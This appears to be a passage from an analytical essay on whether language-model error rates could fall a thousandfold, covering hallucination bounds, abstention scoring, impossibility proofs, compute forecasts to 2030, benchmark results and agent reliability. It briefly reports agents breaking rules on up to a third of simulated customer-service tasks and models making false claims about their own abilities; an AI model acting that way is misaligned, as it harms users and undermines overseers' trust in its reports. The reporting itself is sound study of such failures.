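Here n is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and w is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers and how often those answers occur in text like the training set.

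For birthdays, w is 364. With a billion training examples and s at 20%, the second term is 0.55 percentage points and the third is 0.50, so the error rate is at least 18.9%, minus any miscalibration. The bound is nearly exact, because the same paper proves that a perfectly calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about 20%.

More text may lower this floor only slowly. If the k-th most common fact appears in proportion to 1/k^1.5, the number of facts seen exactly once in n statements grows as n^(2/3), so their share of the statements falls as n^(−1/3). Cutting the floor a thousandfold would then take a billion times as much text. Cutting the reducible loss a thousandfold takes the same factor when the exponent for text is one-third.

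The bound does not apply to every kind of question. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, since most articles appear in many places. They also find none for it to get 572 < 120,523 wrong, since that follows from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the hallucinations the bound does cover come from the many rare facts in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one general version of the bound no longer implies any minimum error rate once the training set is large enough compared with the set of statements missing from it.

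Other error floors apply only to one type of model. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. OpenAI's team proved that a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time on such a pair, but this limit doesn't apply to a model that uses the whole sentence. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted one.

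### Declining to answer and looking things up

The bound on hallucination applies only to models with a small δ. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A calibrated model says "I don't know" about as often as its training text does, whether or not it knows the answer, so a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ. OpenAI's team also describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know".

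Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can reduce it after pre-training by giving up some calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model to favour facts it has learned well reduces hallucination.

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

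| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one and almost as many right answers. But when it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, so it was far from reliably withholding its wrong answers.

Tests often discourage models from declining to answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only raise the score. OpenAI's team found that nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The team proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

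To keep wrong answers below one in 10,000, the confidence threshold t would have to be 0.9999 and the penalty for a wrong answer 9,999 points. The model would also have to distinguish answers that are 99.99% likely to be right from those that are 99% likely, and developers would need tens of thousands of answers to check that it could. In principle, though, this could cut wrong answers a thousandfold even if the model's knowledge did not improve. The model would answer fewer questions, and users may abandon one that declines half of them.

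Looking facts up reduces that burden. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model consult a database of facts when it answers, even one built only from its training text. Such a database helps with facts that the model read but did not retain. A search of newer or private documents can supply facts that were never in the training text, though it can also return a wrong page. In Majumdar's terms, the database and the search both close part of the resolvable gap. Neither helps with a birthday that nobody recorded, and the model can avoid an error on such a question only by declining to answer.

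### Questions that no program can answer

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing from the theory of computation that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. They argue that searching for facts or adding another model as a checker can reduce hallucination but never eliminate it.

One proof that some errors cannot be removed uses diagonalization, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. We can number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the right answer to each question to differ from the answer given by the model with the same number. For example, if model 0 answers "yes" to question 0, the right answer is "no". Every model is then wrong about at least one question.

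But the proof defines the right answers so that they contradict the models' answers. It shows that no model can be right under every possible definition of the truth, whereas the right answers to questions about chemistry or tax law do not depend on models' outputs. One failure among infinitely many questions also has no effect on the error rate.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many questions. But their proof mistakenly assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so each model again fails only once. Assigning questions to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix the proof, but the right answers would still be artificial.

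The argument from the halting problem concerns a real question, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only a thousand programs, adding a list of a thousand corrections would let it solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same is true of any finite number of errors, so a model that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

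Mohsin and colleagues say that such cases are not contrived, since programmers do ask whether a loop will end. But most loops that programmers write are easy to analyse. For example, a loop that counts to ten will end, while a loop that never changes its stopping condition will run forever. It is harder to tell whether a program will end if it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. A model could also fail on infinitely many questions but do so extremely rarely. If it failed only on questions number 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would fail seven times in the first million questions.

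The proof also assumes that the system must always answer. A cautious system can say that a program stops if it has seen the program stop, say that the program runs forever if it has a proof, and otherwise say that it does not know. It leaves some questions unanswered but is never wrong.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model with finite memory cannot reproduce every possible function, because there are more functions than settings of its parameters. That is true, but nearly all of those functions are long lists of random answers that nobody needs. Storing the birthdays of all 8 billion or so people alive would take about 8.5 bits per person, or roughly 70 billion bits. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each has over a trillion bits of memory. It needs most of that memory for other things, but it can also look up dates in a database, so its own memory does not limit how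 many facts it can use.

They also estimate that a model needs a number of examples that grows as m/ε², multiplied by a logarithm, to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε. For a million facts and an error rate of 1%, that is about 180 billion examples if the constant is 1 and the allowed chance of failure is also 1%. This estimate is far too high. If the examples are correct and each fact is equally likely to appear, a simple list of every fact seen has a 99% chance of being complete after about 18 million examples, and then it makes no errors. The proof wrongly treats a sufficient number of examples as necessary.

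These impossibility proofs show that errors cannot reach zero on every question anyone could construct. A thousandfold cut in errors on ordinary tasks does not require that, so none of the proofs rules it out.

### Questions that larger models still get wrong

Researchers can also look for errors that persist as models grow. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 26 models from five series, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about detailed photographs and documents. They also varied image size, since a larger image gives the model more detail and takes more compute. Each case in their analysis is one question across all models in a series and all image sizes.

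All five series answered 3,166 questions, which gave 15,830 cases. Of these cases, 34.1% were "ceiling bound", meaning that their average accuracy was below 20%. In the quarter of each case's tests that used the most compute, 85.3% of the ceiling-bound cases still had an accuracy below 20%, and only 6.6% reached 50%.

Some of that persistence follows from the definition, since a case with low average accuracy is likely to have low accuracy at high compute too. Zhao and colleagues therefore classified all 19,890 cases in their full data using half of the tests and measured accuracy on the other half. The models answered ceiling-bound cases correctly only 7% to 9% of the time. No question had more than eleven options, so random guessing would have done better, which means the models tended to choose particular wrong answers. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

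Scaling can still affect questions on which models score low. As compute rose from the lowest quarter to the highest, the probability models assigned to the right answer rose by more than 5 points in 32% of the ceiling-bound cases and fell by more than 5 points in 28%. When the team counted only cases with low scores and almost no response to compute, the share of the cohort fell from 34% to between 8% and 10%. If models always got 8% of questions wrong, a model that began with half its answers wrong could cut its errors only about sixfold.

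Average scores can hide these cases. The team fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to error rates, with terms for model size and image detail, plus a floor. Of 40 fits to groups of questions, 26 had a floor of 1% or less, and ten had a floor of 20% or more. The worst combination of subject and skill was reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images, with a fitted floor of 78%. For reading text in images, most floors were close to zero. Many individual floors are very uncertain, with intervals running from almost zero to over 50%.

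Following each question separately would work equally well for text, but the one-third figure does not apply to text. Some failures may come from details that the models could not see, a problem that text-only questions do not have. The models also had to answer with a single letter and could write at most 48 tokens, so they had almost no room to reason. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the tests cannot show what a larger or better-trained model would do.

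Results on METR's software tasks suggest that some errors a model makes on every attempt disappear in later models. GPT-5 never completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon implies that it fails no more than about a fifth of the time at that length, so it can probably complete at least some of the tasks that GPT-5 never did.

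## How much more compute is available and what it would buy

If the compute exponent is 1/6, a tenfold cut in the reducible loss takes about 10^6 times the compute, and a thousandfold cut takes about 10^18 times. With Coveney and Succi's rounded exponent, a thousandfold cut in total loss takes 10^30 times the compute. Developers might come close to a 10^6-fold increase in the early 2030s, with a lot of help from better algorithms, but 10^18 and 10^30 are far out of reach.

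### The largest training runs

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a well-known public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 850 times Chinchilla's compute. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

Figures for closed models are much rougher because their developers disclose little. Epoch AI lists 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the number speculative because it rests on guesses about the company's smaller models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

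*Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives one estimate for 2026, based on electricity and chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, supposes that a leading company could devote 300 megawatts to pre-training in late 2025, enough for 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Running at 40% of full speed for three months, the chips would deliver 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 2.6 times the figure for Grok 4. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used about that much. This is an outsider's inference, and either the number of chips or the length of the run could easily be off by a factor of two.

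### Chips, power and money

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, buying better ones and running them for longer. Training runs are close to their maximum useful length. Epoch AI found that their length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it. On the current trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced longer runs as a source of growth, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

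Chips are improving more slowly than training runs are growing. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

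The leading companies have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide, and its computing power had been growing about 4 times a year. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the industry.

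To keep compute growing fourfold each year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, even allowing for better chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can spend more than they take in for a while, but only if lenders or investors expect large profits.

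Electricity looks less restrictive for the next few years. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so nine months at that capacity would provide roughly 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 80 times Grok 4's compute.

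Predictions that compute growth would soon stop have been wrong before. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, written soon after GPT-4 came out, pointed out that chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and memory had sped up only 30-fold in 20 years while peak chip speed had risen 90,000-fold. By its calculation, if memory were the limiting factor, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030. By 2025, however, Grok 4 had used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

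### The forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's forecasts are at the high end. It projects that, on current trends, training compute will grow a thousandfold from 2025 to 2030, which would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. In a separate analysis of chip manufacturing, it estimates that one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Epoch AI thinks growth of 4 to 5 times a year is likely to continue, and sees the main uncertainty after 2030, when a single run might need more power than the largest power stations produce.

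Nesov's projections are lower, at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a 2028 model, 10^29 for 2030 and 2.2 × 10^29 for 2031, so growth falls to about 2.2 times a year after 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If "more slowly" means that each tenfold increase takes three to four times as long, growth would fall from 5 times a year to between 1.5 and 1.7 times. Progress that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

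In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects a small slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each have diminishing returns, and that some recent gains came from increases in compute that developers cannot repeat. He allows that a new method could change this.

Nesov's forecast for compute in 2030 is 10^29, and Epoch AI's central forecast is 9 × 10^29. At an exponent of 1/6, nine times the compute lowers the reducible loss by a factor of only 1.4.

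### What better algorithms add

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. The usual estimate is that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a similar figure, 3.5, with a different method. It compares training compute with time horizons in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and works out how much of the growth in time horizons compute cannot explain.

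Higher estimates use different measures. Work at Epoch AI based on benchmark scores instead of loss gives a factor of about 6 a year. The highest estimates, factors of 16 to 60, measure how much less compute a later model needs to match a score that a leading model has already reached. The later developer knows that the score is possible and can often train on the leader's output. A developer trying to make fewer errors than any existing model has neither advantage, so the highest estimates are weak evidence of how soon the lowest error rates will fall.

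Some gains also depend on scale. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute by better balancing parameters and text. For a model ten times larger than Gopher, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, it would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 21. This improvement saves more in larger runs, but a developer can make it only once.

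A more recent case is the sparse model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. By Nesov's reading of the published experiments, a model that activates an eighth of its parameters does as well as an ordinary model with 3 times the compute, and one that activates a thirtieth does as well as an ordinary model with 6 times. But the best number of training tokens per active parameter rises by the same factors, so the gain shrinks when text is scarce. Nesov expects a 2028 model to have 15 times the compute of a 2026 one and twice the benefit from sparsity. Together these would give 30 times the effective compute, but he lowers the estimate to about 20 because the model would have less than a quarter of the text it needs.

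Time horizons rose with compute at the same rate in the Llama and Qwen families, although their developers used different methods. This suggests that other gains do not depend on scale. If so, a better method acts like a fixed multiple of compute and does not change the exponent.

### How long each multiple would take

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and algorithms contribute a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* offers a more cautious case, in which AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. Hardware then contributes a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year.

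| Yearly growth | Years to 10^6 | Years to 10^18 | Years to 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times (compute and algorithms) | 5 | 15 | 26 |
| 5 times (compute alone) | 9 | 26 | 43 |
| 4.2 times (steady investment share, with algorithms) | 10 | 29 | 48 |
| 1.4 times (better hardware alone) | 41 | 123 | 205 |

Nobody could pay for training runs to keep growing at their current rate for 15 years. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and training costs have been rising 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a run would cost about $300 billion after five years and about $39 trillion after nine, which is roughly a third of the world's present yearly output. After 15 years, it would cost several hundred times that output.

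Energy sets a harder limit. Nesov's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips imply about 2 × 10^12 FLOP of training per joule. At that rate, a run with 10^18 times Grok 4's compute would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in a week. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year for the whole 15 years, physical compute would still have to grow by a factor of 5 × 10^10, and one run would use as much energy as the world now uses in about 20,000 years.

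More efficient chips would lower these figures, but probably not by enough. Engineers have made chips faster mainly by shrinking transistors, and the Asterisk essay forecast that this would end around 2030. Heat can randomly switch very small transistors on or off, and the light used to etch circuits cannot draw details much smaller than its wavelength. Stacking transistors in layers and designing chips for a single purpose could help for longer. In the essay's scenarios, a chip's peak speed in 2040 ranges from 100 to 100,000 times the 2022 level.

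Better algorithms could in principle make up the difference, but a threefold gain every year for 38 years would have to come from methods nobody has yet described. The past trend also includes one-off improvements, such as a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

The table below converts the forecasts for 2030 into cuts in the reducible loss, using an exponent of 1/6. The last column assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year from 2025, which multiplies effective compute by 243 by 2030.

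| Forecast for 2030 | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Cut from compute alone | Cut with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | 10^29 | 200 | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Epoch AI, current trends | 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| Epoch AI, chip supply | 9 × 10^29 | 1,800 | 3.5 times | 9 times |
| Epoch AI, chip supply, top of range | 5 × 10^30 | 10,000 | 4.6 times | 12 times |

Scaling therefore seems likely to provide at most about one of the three tenfold cuts in errors by 2030. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that developers can find enough extra text to match the compute.

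### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, relied mainly on a much larger pre-training run and did not reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that it answered about 37% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA incorrectly, compared with about 62% for GPT-4o, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7.

OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, and outside estimates of the ratio differ. Ord puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at about 10 times what was usual at the time. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 used 6 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4o used 2 × 10^26, a ratio of 3. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, a ratio of 10 implies an exponent of 0.22, and a thousandfold cut in errors would take 10^13.5 times the compute. A ratio of 3 implies an exponent of 0.46, and the same cut would take 10^6.5 times the compute.

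Two models are too little evidence to choose between answers that differ by a factor of ten million. Both exponents are higher than 1/6, which fits the view that errors on tasks can fall faster than the reducible loss. But both are probably too high. GPT-4.5 was nine months newer, so some of the improvement must have come from better data and methods. SimpleQA also favours large models, because it asks for obscure facts and models with more parameters can store more of them.

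The step to GPT-4.5 helped less on other tasks. While OpenAI was developing the model under the name Orion, employees reportedly told The Information that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini later gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than GPT-4.5, mostly because it often declined to answer.

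### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

GPT-5, released six months after GPT-4.5, probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better returns from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. New methods for training reasoning models let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

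Reinforcement learning was an unusually good use of extra compute because it started so small. A tenfold increase in its compute adds only 9% to the training total when it uses 1% as much as pre-training, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when the two use equal amounts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year.

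Ord estimated in the discussion thread that developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute. They could then increase it tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a run of that size. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total supply of compute.

The returns to extra compute for reinforcement learning also look poor. A model might write 5,000 tokens in an attempt at a problem and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information, whereas pre-training gives it a correct next token to learn from at every position. In an essay on how reinforcement learning scales, Ord compared OpenAI's published charts and concluded that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as longer reasoning to produce the same gain. Matching the gain from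 ten times more reasoning would therefore take about 100 times more reinforcement learning.

In OpenAI's charts for o1, each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy on a mathematics contest by a similar number of percentage points, whether the compute is used for training or for reasoning. These gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and the charts do not show how much compute it would take to remove the last few errors.

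Measured progress has nevertheless been fast. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The November 2026 update shows a straight line, with no sign yet of the slowdown Ord expects from 2027. The index measures how hard a test models can pass, so a steady rise in points does not correspond to any fixed reduction in errors.

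The compute for longer reasoning is supplied separately from training compute, because users pay for it with each question. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear score, so the benefit of extra thinking may be much smaller elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6 times. This growth makes it cheaper to generate several answers to a question and take a vote.

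The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that if compute grows half as fast, in orders of magnitude per year, the length of tasks that AI can complete will also grow half as fast. Its doubling time, which has been 129 days since 2023, would become 258 days. By Ord's half-life arithmetic, language models would then need about seven years, instead of three and a half, to make a thousand times fewer errors on tasks of a given length.

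## How far error rates have fallen and whether a thousandfold fall could be measured

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, give a more direct estimate of how far errors have fallen than time horizons do. Developers usually report the share a model gets right, so the error rate is 100% minus that share.

Progress can look very different when scores are converted to error rates. A rise from 90% to 99% adds fewer points than a rise from 50% to 60%, but it cuts errors tenfold instead of by a fifth. In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, plotted the MMLU scores of successive OpenAI models. He saw huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then a small one to GPT-4 Turbo, and took this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns. Marcus acknowledged that scores have to flatten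 as they approach 100%, so he also checked a word puzzle on which models still had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4 Turbo was only modestly better than GPT-4 there too.

### The largest falls

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model of that name, released in September 2026, with several others. The table below uses three of the tests: research-level mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

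| Test | Best model's error rate in mid-2025 | Lowest error rate in OpenAI's 2026 comparison | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 95% | 2.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | about 40-fold |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 84% | 5.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | about 17-fold |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 35.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) | less than 3-fold from any start |

The last row needs no starting figure because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For the same reason, a test can show a thousandfold fall only once a model's error rate on it is 0.1% or lower.

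The FrontierMath row compares two different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original set, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed many of the problems, so part of the later fall in errors came from these changes. On the 41 private problems in the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol got seven wrong (a score of 83.0%) and Astra got one wrong (97.6%).

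OpenAI also reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the best of several runs makes the error rate look lower than it would from a single run, especially on a small test.

One result in OpenAI's comparison looks close to a thousandfold fall, but it depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra, which OpenAI ran with its own harness, scored 99.9%. The shortfall from a perfect score fell about 900-fold, from 92.2% to 0.1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but 62.7% with the standard one. Using Astra's standard score, the shortfall fell only about 2.5-fold. The shortfall is also not strictly an error rate, because ARC-AGI-3 takes account of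 how efficiently a model acts.

Most of the other falls are much smaller. On about two-thirds of the capability tests for which OpenAI gives scores for both models, Astra's shortfall was more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On LifeSciBench, a biology test, the shortfall went from 40.1% to 39.7%. On OpenAI's internal hallucination test, the rate fell about threefold, from 12.2% to 4.2%, but that test seems to cover false claims a model makes about its own abilities, so it is weak evidence about errors of fact. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from about 62% for GPT-4o to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and much of that fall came from the newer model declining to answer more often.

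Researchers rarely follow one test down to very low error rates, because they replace it once models do well. In about 2021, an OpenAI model got 55% on a school mathematics test, compared with 60% for children aged nine to 12, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. OpenAI's best model passed it easily in 2023, and researchers moved on to harder exams. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also say AI abilities are getting harder to measure.

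A model's measured error rate can rise again on a new test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026 and gave each model a budget of $300 per problem. Astra, which had missed one problem in 41 on Tier 4, failed to solve 97% of these. Its abilities had not changed, so an error rate means little without a description of the tasks.

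### Reliability across 15 models

A fixed test given to many models shows the trend more clearly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent, which uses software tools and takes actions. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated airline customer.

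The Princeton team used twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness measures whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often and how badly it breaks rules.

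For example, if p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)^2. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The following figures come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
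| Tasks failed | 83.3% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Match between average confidence and success | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept when requests are reworded | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

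The most accurate agent failed about a quarter as often as the least accurate. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Zhou and colleagues had already argued in *Nature* in 2024 that capable models can be unreliable.

The comparison between reliability and accuracy is less clear than it looks. Overall reliability averages the first three groups, and most agents already had robustness scores above 0.9, which left little room for improvement. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency, which is why the least accurate one scored 0.80. An agent that succeeded 99.99% of the time on every task would automatically have an outcome consistency of almost 1. A reliability of 0.87 therefore can't be converted into a number of nines. *New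 Paper*, a post about an earlier version, called the findings tentative. That version used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, but the general trend remained after the correction.

The scores for telling successes from failures matter more for a thousandfold cut in errors, because an agent that can detect its failed attempts can withhold them or ask for help. The most accurate agent had only a 54% chance of being more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out correct results, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. An agent this bad at detecting its own failures cannot remove many of them by declining to answer.

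The rate of rule-breaking fell the most. The least accurate agent broke a rule on 33% of tasks and the most accurate on about 1%, roughly a thirtyfold fall. Another language model judged the violations, so that figure depends on the judge's accuracy. Even a 1% rate would be very high in some industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

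### The march of nines

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that self-driving cars had taken so long because of the "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in errors, takes the same amount of work. He said Tesla had taken about five years to gain two or three nines. At that pace, a thousandfold cut in errors, or three more nines, would take another five to seven and a half years.

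This rule is far more optimistic than the scaling laws. If each nine takes the same amount of work, three nines take three times as much work as one. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold cut in the reducible loss multiplies the compute needed by about a million.

The two rules can imply the same rate of progress while resources are growing exponentially. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, each millionfold increase takes about five years. If growth slows, progress almost stops under the scaling law, whereas under Karpathy's rule a team of constant size keeps adding nines at the same pace.

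Karpathy's rule may hold because a team that has fixed the common failures can work on the rarer ones directly. He said that a product runs into "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching". Patel objected that language models already have much of the general understanding that Tesla had to build, so later nines of reliability might come faster. Karpathy doubted that the models already provide so much of what developers need, and pointed out that software engineering covers more kinds of situation than driving.

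Each additional nine of reliability requires ten times as many test trials as the last, both to find the failures and to show that they are gone, even if developers can fix them with the same effort.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model's true error rate is p. Its chance of answering n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if a model makes no errors on n questions, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n.

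| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest error rate still plausible | Test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11% | τ-bench tasks in the Princeton study |
| 43 | 7% | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| 165 | 1.8% | GAIA questions in the Princeton study |
| 338 | 0.9% | All of FrontierMath |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | – |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | – |

Showing that a model's error rate has fallen from 10% to 0.01% takes about 30,000 questions if the model makes no mistakes, or about 47,000 if it makes one. Measuring an error rate of 0.01% to within about a fifth of its value requires roughly 100 errors, which would take about a million questions to collect.

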